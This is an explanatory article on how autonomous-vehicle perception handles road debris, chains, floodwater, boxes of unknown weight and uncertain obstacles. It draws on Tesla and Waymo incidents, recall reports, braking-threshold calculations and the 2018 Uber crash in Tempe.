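Max Logit found the most objects but produced almost 90 false detections for each real object it found. Deep Ensemble had far fewer false detections but missed five of every six objects. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, it would also have to flag 58% of the normal ones. A scan has around 100,000 points, and only a few dozen of them belong to an anomaly.

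These results are a pessimistic guide to how a real car would perform. A detection counts only if it overlaps the object by at least half, so finding one end of a surfboard may count as both a miss and a false alarm. The methods also used single lidar scans without camera images, while a commercial car combines scans and images over time. In other respects the test was easy, because it covered only objects within 50 metres that had at least five lidar points. The car in the earlier example can stop within 50 metres only from speeds up to about 22 metres per second, or 48 miles per hour, so the test leaves out the distances that matter most on a freeway.

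#### Open vocabularies and occupied space

Open-vocabulary methods avoid a fixed list of object types by comparing part of an image with written descriptions. They use models such as CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions, so developers can add "ladder" or "mattress" as text without collecting labelled examples of each. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP mainly to reduce false alarms. The method outlines the road, treats gaps in the outline as possible anomalies, and uses CLIP to discard those that look like something ordinary. In the paper's example images, it produces fewer false alarms than three earlier methods and detects small objects better. This filtering could also make it miss debris, for example if CLIP misclassifies a pale plank as a lane marking.

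Occupancy networks, introduced in the first section, don't have to classify the plank, but their cells must be small enough to represent it. If the cells are 40 centimetres on a side, a plank 10 centimetres high fills only the bottom quarter of a cell that may also contain some road. Halving the length of each side gives eight times as many cells to compute without adding any sensor data. Lidar lines 0.1 degrees apart are 16 centimetres apart at 90 metres, so smaller cells would mostly help at closer range. An accuracy score averaged over all the filled cells in a street would also hardly change if the network missed the plank.

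### A debris strike at 75 miles per hour

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego for Jacksonville, Florida, in a nearly new Model Y with FSD (Supervised) driving. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a large piece of metal on the highway at roughly 75 miles per hour, without braking or swerving, and briefly left the ground (Dnistran, 2025, *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*). Nobody was hurt.

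At that speed, the car would need about 110 metres to stop under the earlier assumptions. The two people had time to react. Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) describes their video, in which the passenger notices the debris early but the driver doesn't put their hands on the wheel until the last second. FSD is driver assistance, so the driver was responsible for avoiding the debris, and both the driver and the system failed to do so.

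The video can't show why FSD didn't react. The system may have missed the metal, classified it as part of the road or classified it as safe to drive over. Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation because a person could see the metal, but a flat piece of metal has little height for a camera to measure.

The damage was serious and included a broken bracket on the front suspension, but the repair estimate of more than $22,000 overstates it. About $17,000 of that was for a new battery. The old one had a fault before the collision, so Tesla replaced it under warranty.

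One collision isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but there is some evidence that this was not a freak event. Jalopnik's *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far* reports that when the car reviewer Edmunds tested the latest FSD software, a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it. By contrast, Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner's later drive of more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without intervention. That is impressive as a test of ordinary driving, but it tests debris avoidance only if there was debris in the car's lane.

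### Chains and gates

Chains are hard to detect because they are thin. At 20 metres, lidar lines separated by 0.1 degrees are 3.5 centimetres apart, so a chain one centimetre thick and stretched level across a driveway can lie between two lines. If the chain sags, it crosses several lines but produces only scattered points, perhaps too few to form a cluster. At the same distance, it would be about one pixel thick in images from the *Lost and Found* cameras.

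Laser pulses also pass around and between the links. A pulse wider than the chain reflects partly from the metal and partly from the wall behind it, and a lidar that keeps only the strongest return may record only the wall. In an occupancy map, each pulse that reaches the wall counts as evidence that the space in front of the wall is empty, and many such pulses can outweigh the few that hit the chain. A gate with thin bars causes the same problem and may look like an open entrance between two solid posts.

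Distance explains missed chains less well than it explains missed freeway debris. A car moving through a car park at 5 metres per second can stop in less than 5 metres, and at that distance the lidar lines are less than a centimetre apart. The sensor should register the chain in time, so a collision at that speed is probably due more to software than to the sensor's resolution.

Waymo's driverless cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in 16 reported collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in May 2024 and initially cited seven of these collisions. Waymo later told it about the other nine. In a letter to Waymo during the investigation, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency wrote that several of the incidents under review involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver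 would be expected to avoid".

The resulting recall covered 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed on 12 May 2025, attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. The report doesn't divide the 16 collisions between the two causes, so they can't all be counted as perception failures. Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones is similarly ambiguous because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists both wrong priorities and failure to recognise the zone.

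Waymo had already updated its fleet by the time of the chain-and-gate recall. It had identified the problem before the investigation and was working on updates. It released the final version on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the report doesn't specify which version that car was running.

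In its letter, NHTSA also asked how Waymo handles traffic control devices, including gates and chains, that someone has moved since the company mapped the area. A driveway that was open during mapping may have a chain across it at night. A system that relies too heavily on the map could treat a few faint points in a normally open entrance as noise.

### Standing water

A car can detect standing water correctly and still misjudge the danger, because the surface doesn't reveal the depth. Suppose a car approaches a flooded dip at 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second). With wet-road braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 62 metres to stop. From that distance, a sensor 2 metres above the road views the water at an angle of less than two degrees, and a calm surface reflects about 80% of the light that hits it at that angle. The camera therefore sees mostly reflected sky and most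 of each lidar pulse bounces away, so a puddle 5 centimetres deep can look almost the same as a flood a metre deep.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month. Neither incident injured anyone.

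Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems because, on higher-speed roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. This looks more like a failure to judge or respond to the water than a failure to notice it. But the recall report leaves the cause blank, so it's unclear whether the software underestimated the depth or had the wrong rule for uncertain depths.

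On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) but didn't change how they detect or respond to water. NHTSA (2026) wrote in its notice acknowledging the recall that the final remedy was still under development.

Weather-based restrictions work only if the warning arrives before the flooding. On 20 May, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and had already paused it in San Antonio.

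A journalist for AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, was riding in a different Waymo that day and got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over into a flooded church car park. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed, and later stopped in water under a bridge. Waymo staff had to reverse it out twice. Waymo told the newspaper that weather alerts are only one of the inputs it uses, but did not answer when asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

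Waymo's cars have also been too cautious around water. In early May, one blocked traffic at water on an Austin street while human drivers in the next lane passed through without trouble, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after its cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). More cautious cars would enter deep water less often but stop for shallow water more often, so reducing both errors requires a better estimate of depth.

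A detailed map could help a car estimate the depth of standing water. The water has a level surface, so if the map gives the height of the road and the car can detect the water's edge, it can calculate the depth. For example, if the edge is 50 centimetres above the lowest point of the road under a bridge, the water there is about 50 centimetres deep, even if it looks shallow. The water level on other vehicles' wheels also shows the depth in their lanes. Under the Atlanta bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through more easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper. Neither method is reliable in a fast-moving flood, which may not have a level surface and can wash away the road beneath it.

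## Why an empty box can look like a solid obstacle

The outside of a sealed cardboard box doesn't show how much the box weighs. Suppose two such boxes, each 40 centimetres on a side, lie 60 metres ahead in neighbouring lanes. One is empty and weighs half a kilogram, while the other holds books and weighs 30 kilograms.

Lidar pulses reflect from the outside of each box, so the car receives about 16 points from either one. Lidar also records the strength of each reflection, which *Cyclops* (2026), a paper on turning lidar readings into colour images, describes as a measure of surface reflectivity. Both boxes have the same reflectivity, and a camera records the same brown cardboard for each. Measuring mass requires lifting or pushing the object, and measuring stiffness (how strongly it resists bending or crushing) requires pressing on it. A car can do neither with its standard sensors.

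Radar waves can pass through dry cardboard, so they sometimes carry information about the contents. When a wave hits a flat surface head-on, the share of its power that reflects is roughly

((√*ε* − 1)/(√*ε* + 1))²

Here *ε* is the material's relative permittivity, which describes how it responds to an electric field. If *ε* is 2, a plausible value for dry cardboard, the surface reflects about 3% of the power and most of the rest continues into the box. Metal reflects almost all of the power.

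The strength of the reflection depends on electrical properties and shape, so it is a poor guide to weight. An upright metal cylinder of radius *r* and height *h*, viewed from the side, has a radar cross-section (its apparent size to radar) of 2π*rh*²/*λ*, where *λ* is the wavelength. For a drinks can 12 centimetres tall, that is about 0.8 square metres at 77 gigahertz, a hundred times the area of the can's outline. A full can gives the same reading as an empty one because the waves don't penetrate the metal. One empty can in the light box could produce a stronger reflection than 30 kilograms of books in the other. Rain also affects the reading, because wet cardboard reflects and absorbs more than dry cardboard.

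### What the difference in weight does to a car

An object of mass *m* that a car hits at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*² relative to the car. At 30 metres per second, that is 225 joules for the empty box and 13,500 joules for the full one. The full box would hit the bumper as hard as if it had fallen 46 metres.

Even the heavy box would slow a two-tonne car by only about 0.4 metres per second, so the people inside would feel little deceleration. The danger is that the box can break the windscreen, damage the suspension, or jam under the car and interfere with the steering.

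Stiffness matters as well as mass, so 30 kilograms of bedding would do much less damage than 30 kilograms of floor tiles. If the empty box crumples by 30 centimetres, the average force on the bumper is 750 newtons. If the full one crumples by only 5 centimetres, the average force is 270,000 newtons, which is 360 times as much even though the full box has only 60 times the energy.

### Wind, dents and other drivers

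Human drivers can't weigh a box from a distance either, but they use indirect clues, and software can use the same ones.

Wind is probably the best of them. If the friction coefficient between cardboard and asphalt is 0.5, a wind of about 5 metres per second (11 miles per hour) is enough to slide the empty box. Moving the full one would take about 38 metres per second, which is hurricane force. A box that starts to slide in a breeze is almost certainly light. But an empty box can also stay still, either because the day is calm or because the box is wedged against a kerb.

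Movement can also be a misleading sign of an object's weight. A box that falls off a truck travelling at 30 metres per second slides about 90 metres whether empty or full, because friction slows both at the same rate. Heavy objects also move when something carries them. In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked how the company's system handles objects that are normally stationary but appear to move, such as those on a trailer.

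A dented box is more likely to be empty, but a box of bricks can have a crushed lid. Dents are also hard to detect in time. At 90 metres, one pixel in the *Lost and Found* cameras covers about 4 centimetres, and the gaps between lidar lines are even wider, so a 2-centimetre dent would barely show up in the data.

The behaviour of traffic ahead shows, at most, what other drivers believe about the box. Drivers who swerve may be as unsure of its weight as the autonomous vehicle is, or may be following the car in front. Those who drive over it may have more ground clearance or may not have noticed it.

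Context helps identify an object when something limits what it can be. *Sim2Radar* (2026), which reconstructs indoor scenes to simulate radar, points out that a grey surface could be aluminium, painted wood or plastic, and that texture alone can't distinguish them. Its vision-language model can infer that a door in a fire corridor is metal because fire codes require it. No such rule governs what people put in boxes, so a carton beside recycling bins is probably empty but could be full of old newspapers.

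Software can also learn what boxes are usually like. Suppose 19 out of 20 boxes on the road are empty like the first one, and the other weighs 30 kilograms. A network that learned to treat every box as light would be right 95% of the time. But the average energy of a collision would be about 890 joules, and the one heavy box in 20 would account for three-quarters of that.

Even that proportion is hard to learn from driving data. A car that steers around a box collects no data on what was inside, and labels usually give only the kind of object. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) has 19 classes of unusual obstacle, including cartons, cardboard, plastic bags, stones and concrete blocks. These classes separate a stone from a bag, but both boxes in the example would be cartons. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel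 Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) goes further by using a language model to rank objects from most to least hazardous. The model works from written descriptions of the scene, so its ranking of a closed box can reflect only what such boxes tend to contain.

### Bags, steam, leaves and billboards

A 10-gram plastic bag hits a car at 30 metres per second with less than 5 joules of energy, so braking hard for it makes little sense. But a bag full of air has a large surface for lidar to detect, and it may drift across the lane at the speed of a small animal. Weight is hard to judge here too, because a tied rubbish bag can hold leaves or rubble.

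Steam and exhaust have no solid surface, but they can scatter enough laser light back to a lidar sensor for it to record dense clumps of points. To identify them, software can look for a shape that changes from one scan to the next, or for a cloud of lidar points with no matching radar reflection. Neither test is conclusive, because a loose tarpaulin also changes shape and may have steel beneath it, and a smooth timber beam lying at an angle may reflect little radar energy back to the car. Even when the software correctly identifies steam, there may be a person behind it.

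Dry leaves are harmless, but a pile of them can hide a kerb, a pothole or a child playing. A box can also contain a child, and people sleeping outdoors use cardboard as shelter. Radar may help, since the human body contains a lot of water and reflects radio waves more strongly than dry cardboard does. Metal packaging can also produce a strong reflection, so a strong return is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a person is there.

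Because a child could be inside the box, the car should estimate more than the damage to itself. At 5 metres per second, hitting a box with a 15-kilogram child inside would involve about 190 joules, less than hitting the empty box at freeway speed. A system that considered only damage to the car would therefore rank the child as the smaller hazard. At low speed on a residential street, a low risk of damage to the car is a poor reason to drive through a box.

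A picture of a vehicle poses the opposite problem, because it looks like a vehicle but isn't one. The Autopian describes a Li Auto L9, a Chinese SUV with driver assistance, that was travelling at just under 50 miles per hour when it passed under a billboard advertising vans and braked hard. A vehicle behind reportedly ran into it, but nobody was seriously injured. Li Auto confirmed that the system had mistaken the advertisement for a real vehicle and promised to improve the software.

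Apparent size may explain why a picture overhead can seem close enough to require braking. A van shown 6 metres wide on a billboard 90 metres away looks as wide to a camera as a real van 2 metres wide at 30 metres. Lidar should be able to reveal the mistake, because the points it measures on the billboard would lie on a flat surface several metres above the road. The L9 had lidar and radar as well as cameras, but the company's reported statement doesn't explain why the lidar and radar readings failed to prevent the braking.

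### Research on weight and material

The problem dates from the start of commercial self-driving research. Edge (2013), in *ELC*, reports a talk by Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that later became Waymo. The project's car had a laser scanner that produced 100,000 points per turn, accurate to 5 centimetres, but it used its cameras mainly for things with known shapes and likely positions, such as traffic lights. The car therefore had detailed information about an obstacle's shape but little about what the obstacle was.

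A year later, the project's director, Chris Urmson, said the sensors couldn't distinguish a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, so the car tried to drive around either (*Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars*, MIT Technology Review, 2014). This is reasonable when the next lane is free, but it doesn't help when the car must either brake hard or drive over the object.

Better recognition has since solved part of that problem. Waymo (2020) described a search tool that finds debris in its recordings, from tyre scraps and plastic bags to a pair of trousers, so that engineers can train networks on it. A modern network should usually be able to tell paper from rock at close range, but recognising a cardboard box doesn't reveal what is inside it.

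Researchers published very little in 2025 and 2026 on estimating an object's weight or hardness at driving distances. Most of the relevant work comes from robotics, where a machine must adjust how firmly it grips objects within arm's reach.

In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) call estimating mass from images and depth readings "fundamentally underconstrained". They recorded about 300 household objects from 30 to 50 centimetres away and asked vision-language models to estimate their mass. They scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.78. This rose to 0.79 when the images included the object's measured dimensions, and to 0.81 when a detector marked the object's position instead. These are good results, since a model that misjudged every object by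 a factor of 1.25 would score 0.8.

The scores are good partly because a kitchen spoon or a mug has a fairly predictable weight. A model that guessed half a kilogram for the 30-kilogram box would score 0.02 on that object. Yokomizo and colleagues also had an image generator draw a cross-section of each object, which raised the average score to 0.80, but the generator sometimes drew parts that didn't exist. It would have to guess the contents of a sealed box.

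Radar can provide evidence about an object's material that a photograph lacks. *FuseGrasp* (2025) found that a glass bowl reflected radar more strongly than a plastic one. *VLMaterial* (2026) combined radar with a vision-language model to identify materials from about 25 centimetres away. It identified five of its seven materials correctly every time, but paper only 80% of the time, because it mistook one smooth paper bottle for metal or plastic. Radar alone was at most 67% accurate for any material. The box in the example is 240 times farther away, and a car can't control whether the box's smoothest side faces the radar.

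In *Vision Meets WiFi*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate density and stiffness throughout an object. A widely used vision network represented a plastic box and a metal container as nearly identical, but the two gave very different readings in a simulation of how WiFi signals scatter from them. The result is encouraging, but the simulation started from each object's known material, so it avoided the noise and clutter of a real measurement. WiFi waves are also several centimetres long, compared with 4 millimetres for car radar, and interact with objects differently.

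Other methods identify a surface's material. *Hyperspectral Sensors and Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews cameras that record many narrow bands of colour and can separate asphalt, water, glass and paint that look alike in an ordinary image. *End-to-End Optimization of Polarimetric Measurement and Material Classifier* (2026) uses polarised light and aims to classify each lidar point separately, while *SMCNet* (2026) classifies surfaces from radar signals measured at different distances. Such sensors might distinguish painted concrete from painted foam if the coatings differ, but they would classify both an empty box and a full one as cardboard.

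One study addresses driving directly, but its evidence is weak. In *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling*, Bheemaiah and Yang (2025) gave a simulated car a database that linked types of objects to properties such as density and elasticity. They tested the car on 15 obstacles, but supplied the name and size of each obstacle instead of having the car detect it. When another lane was free, the car drove through a plastic bag that the simulator's standard autopilot had steered around. The results put collisions and stops in the same category, and some references have placeholder authors such as "Expert" and "Specialist".

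Its most useful result is a failure involving a garden gnome. The system identified the gnome correctly, but the database treated it as a soft doll, when the simulated gnome was actually hard and dense. The gnome became stuck under the car and almost pushed the car out of its lane.

### The Phoenix pole collision

A car can make the same mistake about an object that is fixed to the ground. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. The person waiting for the ride heard the crash, according to The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score*.

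Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision to be possible with a pole or similar permanent object:

1. The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
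4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and steer clear.

The report doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting the object. The perception software gave the pole a score, so it had presumably detected something there, and the false negative was an error in judging the danger. The report doesn't give a cause, so it isn't publicly known why the score was low or whether the software had recognised the object as a pole.

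Such a mistake can be serious even at low speed. A two-tonne car travelling at 3 metres per second has 9,000 joules of kinetic energy, 40 times as much as the empty box at freeway speed. A pole set in the ground hardly moves, so the car and the pole absorb most of that energy. Lidar and cameras also don't directly measure whether an object is anchored.

An alley makes several of the four conditions likely to occur together. Alleys often have no kerb, so there may be no hard edge to map, and utility poles can stand within the paved area. A car picking up a passenger there has to pull over close to the poles, often with nothing else nearby to avoid. Multiplying the separate odds of the four conditions would therefore make the collision seem much less likely than it was.

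Waymo installed software with an improved response to poles between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June every affected car was using a map with the missing hard edges added. The map helps the car avoid a known pole even if the damage score is wrong. It can't do this for a pole installed after the last map update, so the car still needs a reliable score.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 June, covering 672 vehicles, all capable of driverless operation. NHTSA acknowledged it two days later in *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024). According to EVMagz, the agency cited this recall and the later one for chains and gates when it closed its wider investigation of Waymo.

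### Soft objects that a car should not drive through

A car also has to determine whether it is allowed to drive somewhere, which a damage score can't show. Police tape across a street weighs a few grams and would do no damage, but a car must stop for it. A speed hump is solid, but cars are supposed to drive over it. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it, where the car may need to turn around.

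In August 2026, a passenger in Austin, Texas, filmed a Tesla robotaxi pushing through a row of flexible plastic posts. The Model Y was driven by its ADS, with no safety monitor aboard. At an intersection, it had turned into a triangular area that the posts closed to traffic. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026), the car stopped, crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and waited before it drove through with an audible thud. It then continued down the street, and nobody was hurt. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* notes that such posts are meant to flex on impact.

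Electrek argues that the car detected the posts, because it stopped for them several times, and that better sensors would not have helped. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* suggests that the car failed to identify them. It also notes that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, so a detailed map could have included them. The repeated stops make Electrek's account of the detection more convincing. But the car had probably already made a different perception error by treating a closed area as a lane.

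The video isn't enough to establish Electrek's conclusion that the car can't tell plastic from concrete. It is equally consistent with software that correctly classified the posts as soft and then wrongly let the car drive through them for that reason. A test with rigid posts of the same shape and colour would help distinguish the two explanations. A remote operator may also have approved the manoeuvre, but the video doesn't show whether one was involved.

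## Deciding when to brake for an uncertain object

A car often has to brake or drive on before it can determine whether the object ahead is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Braking for a harmless object causes harm C_false, which includes discomfort and the risk from traffic behind. Driving on into a dangerous object causes extra harm C_miss compared with braking.

The expected cost of braking needlessly is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of wrongly driving on is *p* × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when the second is larger, which happens when

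*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a hazard does 50 times as much harm as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the probability of a hazard is above 1/51, or about 2%. For objects at that threshold, it would brake needlessly about 50 times for each real hazard, and each of those decisions would be correct given the available information. A count of needless stops therefore isn't enough to show that a system decides badly.

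In the previous section's example, one box in 20 was heavy and the car couldn't tell which. That 5% chance is above the threshold, so on an empty road the car should brake for every such box.

The rule requires an accurate probability, which a neural network's confidence score may not be. The planner must also receive the object, but a score threshold such as Autoware's 0.35 may filter out an object with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

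### Traffic behind, speed and gentler responses

Hard braking is riskier when another car is close behind. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. A full stop from 30 metres per second shrinks the gap by 45 metres, so a driver following 30 metres behind would hit the car ahead. Slowing by only 5 metres per second shrinks it by 7.5 metres.

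The table uses invented penalties to show how the threshold moves. Hard braking on an empty road has a penalty of 1 unit, and hitting the heavy box at 30 metres per second has a penalty of 51. A car close behind adds a 10% chance of a rear-end collision with a penalty of 50, which raises the penalty for braking to 6. That penalty applies whether or not the hazard is real, so C_miss falls from 50 (51 − 1) to 45 (51 − 6).

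| Situation | Cost of hitting the hazard | Cost of hard braking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 30 m/s, empty road | 51 | 1 | 2% |
| Box, 30 m/s, car close behind | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Box, 15 m/s, empty road | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Pedestrian, 30 m/s, car close behind | 100,000 | 6 | 0.006% |

Halving the speed cuts the energy of the collision to a quarter, so the third row uses a quarter of the damage. At that speed, a 5% chance of a heavy box no longer justifies hard braking. Higher speed lowers the threshold, but the car must also decide from farther away, where fewer lidar points land on the object.

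A small chance of a very bad outcome can outweigh everything else. If one box in 10,000 on a residential street hides a child, that possibility alone adds 10 units of expected harm to driving on, which is enough to justify hard braking even with a car close behind. The chance would be far smaller on a freeway.

In most real situations, the car can also brake moderately. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second has just enough room to stop but brakes only half as hard, it reaches the box at 21 metres per second with half its original energy. Suppose this halves the damage and adds a loss of only 1 unit, because the driver behind has time to respond. Moderate braking then has the lowest expected loss when another car is close behind and the chance of a heavy box is between about 4% and 20%. This option makes the car respond to less likely hazards, but raises the threshold for hard braking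 from 12% to 20%. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to examine the object.

Steering around the box can be better still, but only if the next lane is free. With the table's costs, a one-in-1,000 chance of an undetected motorcyclist there would add 100 units, about twice as much as hitting the heavy box.

### How rare errors add up

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one decision in a million is an isolated false alarm, the car will have one about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,791 cars, the number in Waymo's flooding recall, would have about 1,400 false alarms a day if each car drove ten hours. To limit each car to one false alarm a year, the error rate would have to be below about one in 130 million.

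The total also depends on whether the error rate is per object or per frame, and on whether errors occur in consecutive frames. If the software judges 50 objects in every frame and makes one error per million judgements, a car will have a false alarm about every 33 minutes. If the software mistakes a shadow for a solid object in 20 consecutive frames, the car brakes only once. At one bad frame in a million, such episodes would occur about once every 23 days of continuous driving.

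### Waiting for confirmation

Developers can reduce false alarms by making the car wait to brake until it detects an obstacle in several consecutive frames. This works well for random noise. Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second wrongly reports an obstacle in one frame in 1,000. If the errors are independent, three wrong reports in a row occur about once in 28,000 hours.

Errors in successive frames are usually far from independent. At freeway speed the car moves only three metres between frames, so it sees the same shadow or billboard from almost the same angle and processes it with the same network. Suppose that after one false report, the next frame repeats it 90% of the time. The detector still makes 36 errors an hour, but they come in runs averaging ten frames, and 81% of the runs last for at least three. The car would have about three false alarms an hour despite the check.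 To filter out 99% of the runs, it would have to wait for 45 frames, or 4.4 seconds after the first report, and would travel 132 metres in that time.

Treating repeated evidence as new evidence can also make the car overconfident. Suppose one object in 1,000 is a hazard, and a certain reading is five times as likely from a hazard as from a harmless object. One reading raises the probability of a hazard to 0.5%. A second independent reading raises it to 2.4%, which is above the 2% threshold for braking. If the second frame only repeats the first, the correct probability is still 0.5%.

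Waiting for repeated detections can also cause misses. If a detector picks up a real obstacle in 90% of frames, independently in each, it will detect it in three given consecutive frames only 73% of the time. Requiring three detections in five frames raises this to 99%, but the car may have to wait two frames longer.

Delaying braking to confirm an obstacle is dangerous when the obstacle is close. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 29 metres to stop. If it spends one second confirming an obstacle 29 metres ahead before braking fully, it hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. Braking gently during that second, at 2 metres per second squared, reduces the impact speed to about 14 metres per second and the collision's energy by about a third. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by only 2 metres per second.

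### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars once used a one-second delay of this kind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system still in development, and Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

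| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary at first, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
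| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, even though those positions would have shown it moving steadily across the road. The software then treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people doing so.

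At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and the system detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert her. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it had added this delay because false alarms might cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres.

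When that second ended, the software still didn't brake hard. Uber had designed it to use maximum braking only if that would prevent a collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the delay alone would have done little at that point, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour under that limit, or to about 23 under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later.

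The system had lost much more time earlier. Braking at less than 2 metres per second squared from the first radar detection would have been enough to stop the vehicle. Even an uncertain detection can justify braking this gently, but the software did not slow the vehicle because it did not predict a collision.

The NTSB judged that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a developmental system that is expected to make errors. It objected to combining that delay with a design that would not brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the collision or reduced its severity.

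The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, which she had been throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber had some reason to worry about braking. According to the NTSB, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records don't show how many of those followed needless braking.

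After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and kept an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms. That result is encouraging but limited, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

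### What needless braking has cost

The largest public record of phantom braking concerns Tesla's driver assistance. NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 in February 2022 after a rise in complaints about cars slowing for no visible reason. It covered adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and FSD in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without a recall.

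NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or 25,900 after removing duplicates. That is about one complaint for every 27 cars, although some owners may have complained more than once. The document records no crashes or injuries.

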